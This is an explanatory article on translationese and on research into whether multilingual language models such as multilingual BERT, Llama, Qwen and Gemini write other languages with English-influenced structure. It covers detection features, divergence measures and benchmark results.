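# Do multilingual language models push English structures into the languages they generate?

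## What translationese is and how it is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge collection of existing writing, which for most well-known models is largely English. The same models now write in dozens of other languages, and readers of those languages often complain that the result is correct but sounds translated. They are making two claims, that the text resembles translation and that English is the cause. Linguists have methods for testing both, which they developed before these models existed because readers had long made the same complaint about human translators.

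The English sentence "a silly thing happened" translates word for word into Swedish as *en fånig sak hände*. This is grammatical, but a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann explain in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) that English often attaches an adjective to a nearly empty noun like "thing" where Swedish prefers a pronoun. The pattern is the classic example from Gellerstam's *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (1986), the paper that gave translationese its name. One such sentence doesn't show that a text was translated. The evidence is the frequency of the noun construction, which is higher in Swedish translated from English than in text originally written in Swedish.

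Translationese means the features that set translated text apart from text first written in the same language (original text). It is not the same as bad translation. Kunilovskaya (2026) argues in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* that a translation with no trace of it may border on adaptation, where the writer reshapes the message for a new audience.

Interference is the part of translationese that comes from the particular source language, and the Swedish example is interference from English. A calque is a narrower case, a word-for-word copy of a foreign expression in native words. Two examples from *ConLoan* (Ahmadi, Hess and colleagues, 2025) are the English word "loanword", copied from German *Lehnwort*, and Kurdish *da-bezandin*, copied piece by piece from "download". A loanword also keeps the foreign sound, like *best-seller* in French. Pragmatics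 covers how speakers do things with language, such as request, refuse, thank or show respect. A refusal of an invitation can have faultless grammar and native vocabulary and still be worded in a way that nobody in that country would use.

### Traces of the source and habits of translators

Scholars disagree about how much of translationese is interference. Gideon Toury, an Israeli translation scholar, proposed in 1995 that features of the source text tend to carry over into the translation, and called this the law of interference. It covers both negative transfer, where the feature breaks the habits of the target language and a reader may notice it, and positive transfer, where the feature fits those habits and goes unnoticed. For example, a translator may always choose the Swedish construction that resembles English over an equally good alternative. Each sentence is correct, but the book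 as a whole uses that construction more often than original Swedish writing does. Elke Teich called the effect "shining through" in 2003, and both terms are still in use.

Toury paired interference with a law of growing standardisation, under which translators replace a text's distinctive features with stock expressions of the target language. In *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, Pym gives the example of Australianisms in his own academic articles, which translators either omit or replace with entirely standard expressions.

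Mona Baker, who brought large text collections into the study of translation, looked for tendencies that all translations share regardless of language, and called them universals. Her 1996 list has four: translators spell out what the source leaves implicit (explicitation), use simpler language (simplification), exaggerate the typical patterns of the target language (normalisation) and produce texts that resemble one another more than original texts do (levelling out). Pym points out that all four elaborate Toury's standardisation and that none concerns interference. This omission fits Baker's method, which compares translations with original texts in the same language but leaves out the source texts, so it can show that translations differ but has trouble showing why.

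This distinction matters for language models because only interference is evidence of English influence. A model that writes plain, over-explicit German might have picked up those traits from any source.

### What the detectors count

No single sentence settles the matter, so corpus linguists (linguists who work with large collections of text) count features over long stretches. They avoid content words, because a classifier that relies on "Brussels" or "ladies and gentlemen" is detecting the topic or the occasion. Instead they count function words, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and particles. They also label each word with its part of speech and count the sequences. *En fånig sak* is article, adjective, noun, while *något fånigt* is pronoun, adjective. A Swedish text full of the English-style construction will have too many article-adjective-noun sequences, and a program can detect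 that without any information about the topic.

Sentence length and word length need no explanation. The type-token ratio, a measure of lexical variety, does. It divides the number of different words (types) by the total number of words (tokens). Consider:

*The committee approved the report and the council approved the budget.*

The sentence has 11 tokens. "The" occurs four times and "approved" twice, so there are only 7 types: the, committee, approved, report, and, council, budget. The ratio of types to tokens is 7/11, or about 0.64. Changing the second "approved" to "passed" raises it to 8/11, about 0.73. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so it should only be compared between texts of similar length. Over whole collections the differences are small. In roughly 3,900 words of film dialogue translated into Swedish, Kunz and colleagues measured a ratio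 of 35.0% for a human translator and 33.0% for an older machine translation system.

In *On the Features of Translationese* (2015), Volansky, Ordan and Wintner tested how well a classifier using one feature at a time could separate original English from English translated from other languages. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are as listed in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), where Valentini, Wright and colleagues used the same features to build a detector.

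| Feature | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | Words per sentence | 65% |
| Mean word length | Letters per word | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | Different words over all words | 72% |
| Pronouns | Frequency of each pronoun | 77% |
| Punctuation | Punctuation marks over all tokens | 81% |
| Single parts of speech | Frequency of nouns, verbs and so on | 90% |
| Function words | Frequency of each function word | 96% |
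| Part-of-speech pairs | Frequency of each two-label sequence | 97% |
| Part-of-speech triples | Frequency of each three-label sequence | 98% |
| Function words in context | Triples with at least two function words, the remaining word reduced to its part of speech | 100% |

The weak features at the top of the table are mostly those that researchers associate with simplification, and the strong ones at the bottom reflect grammar. *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (Pylypenko et al., 2021) likewise ties word length and type-token ratio to simplification and part-of-speech counts to interference. Part of the gap is due to the number of features. The type-token ratio gives the classifier one number per text, while function words give it hundreds, and a classifier with more features usually does better. The table is therefore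 weaker evidence for Toury over Baker than it may appear.

### Training a classifier

Researchers train such a classifier on texts known to be original and texts known to be translations. They turn each text into a row of numbers, one per feature, so with 300 features every text is a point in a space of 300 dimensions. A support vector machine, the most common choice, finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The boundary gives each feature a weight. If "therefore" has a positive weight, for example, each extra "therefore" pushes a text towards the translated side. The researchers then test the classifier on texts kept out of the training.

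*A new approach to the study of translationese* (Baroni and Bernardini, 2006) used a combination of support vector machines to distinguish translated from original Italian articles on geopolitics. The two groups made a good test because they were alike in nearly every other respect. *Spotting translationese* (Bernardini and Baroni, 2005) puts the collection at about two million words of original Italian and 900,000 words translated from various languages. The classifier sorted 86.7% of the articles correctly. Of the articles it labelled as translated, 89.3% were, and it found 83.3% of all the translations.

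The experiment most relevant to the dispute between Toury and Baker came five years later. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, used European Parliament speeches, some originally in English and others translated into English from Italian, French, Spanish, German and Finnish. They cut the texts into chunks of about 2,000 words and recorded only the frequencies of 300 function words. Their classifier identified the source language of a translated chunk 92.7% of the time, and most of its errors were among Italian, French and Spanish, which are closely related. So the source language affects how often a translation uses particular function words. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017), in *Found in Translation*, went further and reconstructed family trees of languages from translations.

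Koppel and Ordan then asked whether all translations have something in common. With the five source languages mixed together, the classifier told translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy, which they took as proof that some features appear whatever the source language. This doesn't quite follow, since a classifier trained on all five languages can partly rely on marks specific to each one. Their stricter test trained the classifier on translations from one language and tested it on translations from another. Accuracy was 84.5% to 91.5% among the three Romance languages, and 68.5% to 83.3% between German and the Romance languages. When one of the languages was Finnish, accuracy was near 60%, with one unexplained exception at 80.8%.

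The word "me" shows how a classifier trained on translations from one language can fail on translations from another. "Me" appears about a fifth as often in English translated from Finnish as in original English, so a classifier trained on these translations learns to treat it as a sign of original English. In English translated from German, "me" is more common than in original English, so this cue misleads the classifier.

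Some general tendencies did hold across source languages. English translated from the five languages uses "therefore" nearly twice as often as original English, "furthermore" four times as often, and "he" less than half as often. The extra connectives are consistent with explicitation, in which translators state links that the source leaves to the reader. When Koppel and Ordan restricted the classifier to the 20 words that best separated translations from originals across all five languages, accuracy in the difficult Finnish cases rose above 80%. They describe a continuum in which some effects are shared by all translations, some by translations from one language family, and the rest are specific to one source language.

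Evidence from Chinese gives less support to Baker's proposed universals. Hu and Kübler (2021) found that news translated into Chinese is simpler than original Chinese news in word length, type-token ratio and sentence length, as the simplification hypothesis predicts. But Chinese novels translated from German, Russian, French, Japanese or Spanish have a higher type-token ratio than novels first written in Chinese, and those translated from English have about the same ratio. The share of content words is lower in novels translated from the European languages, but barely lower in those translated from Japanese. Simplification looks more like a tendency than a universal, since it can reverse with genre and weaken with source language. The evidence for interference is much stronger.

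### Where the detectors fail

High accuracy on parliamentary speeches does not carry over to other kinds of text. Rabinovich and Wintner's *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* confirmed in a range of tests that detection gets worse outside the classifier's training domain. Detection is also less accurate on short texts. Kunilovskaya classified English and German parliamentary text using 37 structural features and scored between 74 and 84 on whole speeches, where guessing would score 50. On single segments of about 20 to 28 words, the scores fell to between 56 and 61. Neural classifiers scored above 96 on whole speeches, but Kunilovskaya set them aside because they may exploit signals that have little to do with translation.

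Kunilovskaya used short segments to match each passage with the difficulty of translating it, and so test why translators produce translationese. The hypothesis is that translators under strain save effort by staying close to the source. In written translation from English into German, difficulty explained at most 21% of the variation in how translated a passage looked. In the other direction, it explained at most 10%. Most of the variation is still unexplained, even for human translators, whose source texts are on record.

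People are worse than programs at telling translations from original texts. In *Translationese*, Tirkkonen-Condit found that readers could not readily do this. They took a text for an original when it had many words and constructions specific to the target language, whether or not it was one. So a native speaker's remark that a chatbot's prose "sounds translated" is a reason to investigate, but weak evidence by itself.

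All these classifiers have another limitation, which becomes serious when the text is machine-generated. They can only label a text as original or translated, so anything odd about a chat model's writing, whatever the cause, pushes it towards one of those labels. A graded score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Translationese-index* (2025) proposes one such score, which compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text.

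### Three explanations for translated-sounding model text

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts each next piece of text well across a very large collection, much of it gathered from the web. The model acquires nearly all its ability in Swedish or Korean at this stage, from whatever text in those languages the collection contains. Fine-tuning then uses far less material to turn the text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from example requests with good answers, and preference training, where it learns from ratings of its own answers. English-like habits could enter at either stage, or arise when the finished model runs.

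One explanation is that the training data contains translated text. If much of the Swedish on the web is translated from English, a model that imitates it will write translationese even when it isn't translating. Kunz and colleagues note that translations make up large portions of web-crawled training text, especially in smaller languages, and that developers often translate their instruction-tuning examples because they have no alternative. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that the source language of translated training text affects the grammar that small models learn.

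English-centred processing is a different mechanism. A model trained mostly on English may compute its answer in an internal form close to English and convert it into the requested language only in its last steps. If so, training it on flawless text originally written in Swedish would not fully solve the problem, because the interference would arise each time the model generates an answer.

Assistant style has nothing to do with English as a source language. Chat models may have habits that appear in every language they write, including English, and a detector could mistake some of these for signs of translation. Measures based on the general tendencies on Baker's list are especially vulnerable to this error. For example, text from a model that overuses "furthermore" and its equivalents would score as translated in both Swedish and English. Specific interference, such as an English construction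 where Swedish has its own, is therefore better evidence of English influence than general plainness or a low type-token ratio. All three explanations can also be true at once, to different degrees in different models.

To separate them, a researcher needs the right texts to compare. Original text in the target language, on the same topics and in the same genre, shows what native writing looks like. Human translations from English show what departure from it looks like when English is known to be the source. The same model's English is the control for assistant style, since English cannot suffer interference from English. Suppose a detector flags 50% of a model's German texts as translated and only 5% of German originals. If an English detector flags 45% of the same model's English, the German figure mostly reflects how the model writes in any language. If it flags 5%, assistant style drops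 out as the main suspect. (The numbers are invented, and real ones need some care, because the German and English detectors are separate classifiers with their own error rates.)

Valentini and colleagues use all of these comparisons and add machine translations of English written by people and English written by a model. Both go through the same translation system, so if the detector treats them differently, the difference must come from how the model writes and not from the translation.

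None of this evidence shows whether the translationese comes from translated training data or from English-centred processing. Either would produce more translationese in German than in English, and because so much translated text on the web was originally English, either would leave traces of English in particular. Valentini and colleagues leave the question open and suggest experiments on models whose pretraining data is documented, so that researchers can check how much of the German in it was translated. The alternative is to examine a model's internal computations while it writes.

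## Tests for an English accent in Spanish, Greek, French and Chinese

Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, because the verb ending mostly shows who is acting. *Habita en Perú* means "he or she lives in Peru", and speakers add *él* or *ella* only when the context calls for it. English requires the pronoun. Greek can put the verb before its subject, which English almost never does. If English habits carry over into a model's other languages, the model should assign more probability than native usage warrants to Spanish sentences with subject pronouns and Greek sentences with the subject first.

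Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022) tested this in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by guessing hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Its multilingual version learned from 104 languages, with English the most frequent. For comparison, the researchers used two existing single-language BERT models, BETO for Spanish and GreekBERT for Greek. They assumed that single-language models of this size reflect native usage well enough to serve as the standard.

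### Multilingual BERT

The test sentences came from treebanks, collections of text in which linguists have marked the grammar of every sentence. The Spanish treebank supplied 283 sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without one. The Greek treebank supplied 1,446 sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first, such as one that reads word for word "the score of the game opened Wayne Rooney". Papadimitriou and colleagues did not make matched pairs by deleting pronouns because altered sentences are often awkward, which would have made a test of fluency less reliable.

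For each sentence they recorded the model's score for a single word that stands for the construction. In Spanish this was the main verb, and in Greek it was the subject or the verb, whichever came first. They then calculated a ratio for each model:

r = (average score in the English-like sentences) / (average score in the other sentences)

A single value of r means little, because the two sets contain unrelated sentences. But both models scored the same sentences, so a higher r for multilingual BERT than for BETO suggests that multilingual BERT leans towards the English-like form. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a significantly higher r for multilingual BERT in both languages.

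They did not settle on a cause. English may dominate the training so heavily that the model fits other languages into an internal representation modelled on English. Or the problem may be the non-English data, which may cover fewer subjects, contain more low-quality text and include many translations. Wikipedia articles in other languages, for example, are often translated from English. They thought a mixture of these causes was possible, and did not assume that larger models would behave the same way.

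Multilingual BERT is also a weaker model than single-language BERTs, which could explain the results without any influence from English. In *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?*, Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues (2019) hid 15% of the words in a set of sentences. An English-only BERT restored 46% of the missing word pieces and multilingual BERT 34%. In German, a German-only BERT restored 44% and multilingual BERT 28%. A Spanish pronoun makes the verb easier to guess because it fixes the person and number, and a weaker model may depend more on that hint. In Greek, the scored word is a noun in one set of sentences and a verb in the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both models are tested on the same sentences, but that holds only if multilingual BERT is no worse at Greek verbs than at Greek nouns.

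A smaller problem is that the study uses ratios of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits have no fixed zero, so adding 10 to the score of every word in the vocabulary changes no probability but turns a ratio of 12/10 into 22/20. The study is therefore suggestive, and its lasting contribution is the idea of testing one construction where English and the other language differ.

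### Measuring the distance from human writing

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024; final version July 2025) moved from scoring sentences to analysing text that chat models write. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, they ask whether a model's texts, taken together, could have come from a group of native speakers. They tried to check their measures against human judgement, but annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

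They measure vocabulary and grammar separately. For vocabulary, they work out each word's share of all the words in the human texts (P), do the same for the model's texts (Q), and average the two lists to get a midpoint (M). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of shares is from another. It is the sum, over all words, of the word's share in the first list times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its share in the second list. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD ranges from 0 when the two lists are identical to 1 when they have no word in common.

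Suppose a tiny collection of Spanish by human writers consists of *canta*, *canta* and *ella canta* ("sings", "sings", "she sings"), and a model writes *ella canta* twice. Both samples have four words.

| Word | Human share (P) | Model share (Q) | Midpoint (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ella* | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| *canta* | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 |

KL(P, M) = ¼ × log₂(2/3) + ¾ × log₂(6/5) = −0.146 + 0.197 = 0.051

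KL(Q, M) = ½ × log₂(4/3) + ½ × log₂(4/5) = 0.208 − 0.161 = 0.047

JSD = ½ × 0.051 + ½ × 0.047 = 0.049, or 4.9%

This model overuses the pronoun, as English influence would predict. A second model might write *canta* four times and never use a pronoun. It would be less like English than the human writers are, yet its divergence would be 13.8%, almost three times the first model's. The divergence measures how far a model's output is from human writing, but not whether it differs towards or away from English. The same limit applies to *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi that uses this divergence on newer text. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* found LLaMA's Hindi the closest to human writing among the models it compared, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't show whether English influenced their Hindi.

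The grammar measure works on sentence trees. A parser, a program that analyses sentences, labels each word with its part of speech and links it to the word it depends on. *Ella canta* becomes a verb with a pronoun attached. To compare two trees, the program counts matching labels. It then extends each label with those of its neighbours and counts again, and repeats this once more. *Ella canta* compared with itself gives two matches in each of the three rounds, six in all. Compared with *canta* alone it gives one, because the verbs match at first, but from then on one has a pronoun as its neighbour and the other has nothing. Guo and colleagues rescale these similarities to between 0 and 1 and combine them as follows:

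MMD² = (average similarity among human sentences) + (average similarity among model sentences) − 2 × (average similarity between human and model sentences)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The result is 0 when the model uses the same mix of structures as people do. Like the vocabulary measure, it doesn't show the direction of a difference.

### The scores in English, French and Chinese

To build the benchmark, Guo and colleagues collected the Wikipedia entries viewed most between June 2022 and June 2025 in English, French and Chinese, and kept the 3,722 that appeared in all three lists. They had each model write a summary of every entry in each language and compared these with the human-written summaries. The six models belong to the Llama family from the American company Meta, the Mistral family from a French company, and the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are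 small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns).

All figures below are percentages, and lower means closer to human writing. The human row compares random sets of human summaries with one another.

| Writer | Vocabulary: English | Vocabulary: French | Vocabulary: Chinese | Grammar: English | Grammar: French | Grammar: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
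| Human | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 20.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 32.2 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

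On vocabulary, the models average 3.6 points above the human baseline in English, 8.0 in French and 11.1 in Chinese. The English figure is the control for assistant style. Valentini and colleagues likewise found some translationese in model text in every language, even English, but more in the other languages. So something beyond assistant style affects the models' French and Chinese, though it may not be English interference. A model that has read less Chinese will use Chinese words in less typical proportions whatever its other languages are. The measure also counts content words, so a model that gets more facts wrong about a Chinese topic will drift from the human vocabulary for that reason alone.

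The models' grammar scores, by contrast, average 16.5 in English, 15.5 in French and 16.6 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 is further from human grammar in English than in either other language. Guo and colleagues warn against comparing grammar scores between languages, because the annotation scheme analyses some languages in finer detail than others. Even so, the English scores are so high that a large part of the grammatical distance must come from the way chat models write or from the Wikipedia task.

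Qwen's results are hard to explain by English influence alone. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on more Chinese text than the other models, yet Qwen1.5 has the worst score in every column, including Chinese. Llama 3.1 has the best Chinese scores, although its developers say only 8% of its training text was non-English. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen scores poorly because it was trained partly on synthetic text written by other models, but Qwen's developers have not published the exact composition of their training data.

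The scores also depend on temperature, a setting chosen when the text is generated that controls how often a model picks less probable words. When Guo and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the Chinese vocabulary of every model moved closer to that of human writing. Part of the vocabulary gap therefore comes from how rarely models pick less probable words at low temperatures.

### Whether the distance points towards English

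Guo and colleagues offer separate evidence for the direction, nearly all of it from Llama 3.1. They used t-SNE, which flattens data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map, to plot the grammatical structures of Llama's Chinese, human Chinese and human English. On the map, Llama's Chinese lies closer to human English than to human Chinese, and its French shows a weaker version of the same effect. This is weak evidence by itself, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Measuring the distance between Llama's Chinese and human English with the MMD formula would give firmer evidence.

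The counts of particular patterns are more convincing. They give the number of occurrences in every 40,000 sequences of the same length.

| Pattern | English example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective | "blue and white" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | "he was named" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | "at the end of" | 300 | 3 | 22 |

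Chinese often lists adjectives without a conjunction and uses the passive less than English does. In every row, Llama's figure for Chinese lies between the two human figures, as interference predicts. But Guo and colleagues picked these patterns to illustrate English influence. A stricter test would take every pattern that Llama overuses in Chinese and count how many are common in English. It would also include Llama's own English, since a chat model may overuse paired adjectives in any language.

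The human Chinese column may also be unreliable. Guo and colleagues treat Wikipedia as native writing, but Papadimitriou and colleagues name it as a likely source of translated text. If some of the Chinese summaries were translated from English, the human texts already show English influence, and the table understates English influence on Llama.

Guo and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by giving the models the same task with the request in English instead of Chinese, while still telling them to answer in Chinese. Every model's Chinese moved further from human Chinese. For French answers, the effect varied from model to model. Only the language of the request changed, so English in the input does affect the output, at least in Chinese, but the measure still can't show that the change was towards English.

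*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an experiment by Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux (2024) that classified the errors in French and Dutch texts generated by GPT-4 and two smaller models. Clear English influence accounted for 16% of the linguistic errors, a sizeable share for one cause, though most errors had other or unclear causes.

### Training models towards native Chinese

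Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. The preferred answers were existing Chinese texts written by people. The rejected ones were the same texts after a model had translated them into English and back into Chinese, which keeps the meaning and adds signs of translation. They discarded pairs whose two versions differed too much or too little, leaving 10,050 training pairs for essays and 4,281 for question answering. They also looked for French data but found no suitable collection of texts originally written in French.

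They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 in this way and tested them on new prompts. They also used CMMLU, a Chinese exam-style benchmark covering many subjects, to check whether the training had harmed the models' general ability. The figures below are for models trained on rejected answers that the models themselves had generated.

| Task and model | Vocabulary distance | Grammar distance | CMMLU accuracy |
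|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, Llama 3.1 | 34.89 → 35.06 | 12.63 → 12.59 | 55.38 → 55.62 |
| Essays, Qwen2 | 41.45 → 40.60 | 22.66 → 22.41 | 80.08 → 80.36 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 | 28.05 → 28.01 | 12.19 → 9.44 | 55.38 → 55.47 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 28.09 → 26.92 | 12.25 → 11.19 | 80.08 → 80.49 |

Accuracy on CMMLU rose slightly in every case after the training. The gains in naturalness are less uniform than Guo and colleagues suggest. When they recalculated their measures on random samples, the results varied by up to 5%, and every vocabulary change in the table is smaller than that. The clearest gain is in the grammar of Llama's answers to questions, where the distance fell by 23%. Training on the other model's rejected answers gave broadly similar results.

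An essay about a table-tennis contest shows the kind of change the training was meant to produce. Before training, Llama ended the essay with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", a passive that is grammatical but rare and too formal. Afterwards, it wrote that the fastest person had won.

This gain does not prove that the training removed an English accent, because much of it may come from teaching the model to prefer human writing to machine writing in general. Guo and colleagues also made rejected answers by having a model paraphrase the Chinese text without translating it, and training with these answers worked only slightly less well. They wrote the paraphrasing instructions in English, though, so English was not entirely absent.

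### Tests on newer models

The closest successor to the BERT study is *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 39 models on pairs of sentences that differ in one construction. For example, a French speaker says *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", while *Je joue le violoncelle* copies the English. The benchmark, CALQUE, has 5,583 such pairs in seven languages, each with a native speaker's judgement of which version is better. Nakai and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences, corrected for sentence length and word frequency, and count a failure when the model favours the foreign construction. A model that chose at random would fail about half the time.

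| Model | English | French | German | Chinese | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 5.1% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 8.8% | 19.9% | 52.5% | 45.3% | 53.4% | 45.3% | 65.7% |
| Swallow 13B (further training on Japanese) | 6.2% | 28.9% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 37.8% | 72.6% |

Larger models did little better. Swallow, a much smaller and older model, has the lowest failure rate in Japanese of all 39 models, so the language of the training text seems to matter more than size.

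To test whether English in particular is responsible, Nakai and colleagues wrote Japanese sentences that copy constructions from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. All were clearly worse than the native Japanese versions, but the models had more trouble rejecting the copies from English than those from the other languages. This comparison, which the French and Chinese benchmark lacked, favours English interference over a general weakness in Japanese.

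The failure rates do not show how often models make these errors in everyday writing. Nakai and colleagues looked for constructions that English-speaking learners get wrong and gave priority to those on which an existing model often failed. This selection raises the rates and may explain part of the difference between English and the other source languages. Scoring bare sentences is also unreliable for some chat models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fails on 6.2% of the English pairs before its chat training and on 52.8% after it, which is very unlikely to mean that it has forgotten English. The benchmark also does not separate the effect of translated training text from that of English dominance, a concern that Papadimitriou and colleagues raised four years earlier.

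Researchers have also measured pronoun dropping in generated Italian, which omits subjects much as Spanish does. Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, compared professional film descriptions for blind viewers with versions from two AI systems. The human describers dropped 92% of subject pronouns, GPT-4o dropped 80%, and a system built on small Qwen models dropped 51%. English influence would predict these lower rates, but the systems first described each scene in English and then condensed the result into Italian, so this is partly a translation experiment. A professional describer marked English wording in the Italian of both systems, while another marked none in German produced by the same process. For Chinese, which also drops pronouns, *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tests whether models understand sentences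 with missing pronouns and leaves the models' own writing to future work.

Native speakers still find English-patterned syntax in the output of much stronger models. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), they rated 72 responses in Indian languages written in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 points out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3, and much of the difference was in naturalness. The raters noted English syntax, unsuitable register and odd word choice, which an automatic measure of similarity in meaning had missed.

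Evidence from Korean points the other way. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tracked journal abstracts from 2019 to 2026, a period in which words typical of language models became more common. Marks of translated Korean became less common, though they should have increased if authors were increasingly producing their abstracts from English. The share of abstracts with *e uihae*, the equivalent of "by" in a passive sentence, fell from 7.9% to 5.7%, and the share with an explicit plural ending, which Korean often omits, fell from 57.8% to 32.9%. When a model translated English abstracts into Korean, *e uihae* appeared in 11.1% of them, but when a model polished Korean abstracts from 2019, the share stayed near its 2019 level.

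## A translation detector applied to model text in five languages

A model may favour an English construction when it compares two isolated sentences and still write prose that reads like an original. Valentini and colleagues tested models' prose in an experiment published in August 2026. Two chat models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3, wrote texts in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. A detector trained to separate human translations from human originals then classified the texts. It labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although none of them was a translation.

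### Training on human writing only

For each language, Valentini and colleagues trained a separate support vector machine on the features that Volansky, Ordan and Wintner had tested on English, such as function words and sequences of parts of speech. Native speakers wrote half of the training texts, and human translators produced the other half. German, Spanish and English had 3,200 samples of each kind, Greek had 2,800 and Pashto only 400. Most of the material comes from debates in the European Parliament, where professional translators work into their native language. The Pashto originals come from Wikipedia.

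The detector was trained only on human writing. If the translated half of the training data had included machine translations, the detector might have learned to recognize machine writing, and would then have labeled any chatbot's German "translated" for that reason alone.

Each sample is about 2,000 tokens long, and the method needs that length. In *Do not Rely on Relay Translations*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2021) trained a similar classifier on parliamentary paragraphs that averaged 78 words. Its accuracy on direct translations ranged from 67% for Spanish translated from English to 75% for German translated from Spanish.

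Neural networks do much better on short texts, partly because they use topic as a clue. In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on German paragraphs of about 80 tokens. A version of BERT reached 92% accuracy, while the older method, a support vector machine with hand-picked features, reached 73%. Some of BERT's lead came from place names, because speeches translated from Spanish mention Spain more often than speeches by Germans do. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) estimated that topic alone could sort the same paragraphs with up to 62% accuracy, and they recommend using that figure as the baseline instead of 50%. The older method relies less on topic, so it suits Valentini and colleagues' question better, even though it needs longer texts.

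### What each comparison rules out

The test texts differ in who wrote them and who, if anyone, translated them. For each kind, the test set has 800 samples each in German, Spanish and English, 700 in Greek and 100 in Pashto.

| Writer | Translator | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | None | How often the detector wrongly flags native writing |
| Person | Person | Whether it recognises new examples of the kind it trained on |
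| Person | Machine translation system | Whether it learned signs of translation in general or only the habits of the Parliament's translators |
| Person | Gemini or Llama | How translated a model's text looks when the model really is translating |
| Gemini or Llama | None | Whether a model's own writing resembles translation |
| Gemini or Llama | Machine translation system | How a model's writing looks after a real translation |

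The machine translations are a useful check on the detector. In English, it labelled 90% of them as translated, although its training data contained no machine translation. If it had learned only the style of the Parliament's translators, it should have missed most of them.

When Gemini and Llama translated human texts, the detector identified nearly all of the output as translated in every language except Pashto. These percentages help interpret the free-writing results, which come from the same models and detectors.

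| Language | Gemini translating | Llama translating | Gemini writing | Llama writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100% | 100% | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 99.6% | 95.3% | 56.6% | 34.7% |
| Greek | 100% | 92.2% | Lower than in German and Spanish | Lower than in German and Spanish |
| Pashto | 83.0% | 78.0% | Lower than in German and Spanish | Lower than in German and Spanish |

### German and Spanish

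With 800 samples per model, sampling error shifts these percentages by three or four points at most. The gap of about 22 points between Gemini and Llama is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it is nearly the same in both languages. No single number describes how translated "AI German" sounds, because two models of the same generation differ on the same task by more than a third of the higher figure.

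Both models' text looks much less translated when they write freely than when they translate. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor output in many languages to failures in an implicit translation step, in which a model composes its answer in English and then translates it internally. If that step worked like ordinary translation, the detector should flag nearly all of the models' free German, but it flags 60.2% and 37.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the hypothesis, because the translated texts started as complete human speeches with English sentence structure, while whatever a model holds internally before it writes may not have sentences at all.

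Valentini and colleagues consider internal translation plausible, but they do not rule out imitation of translated training text.

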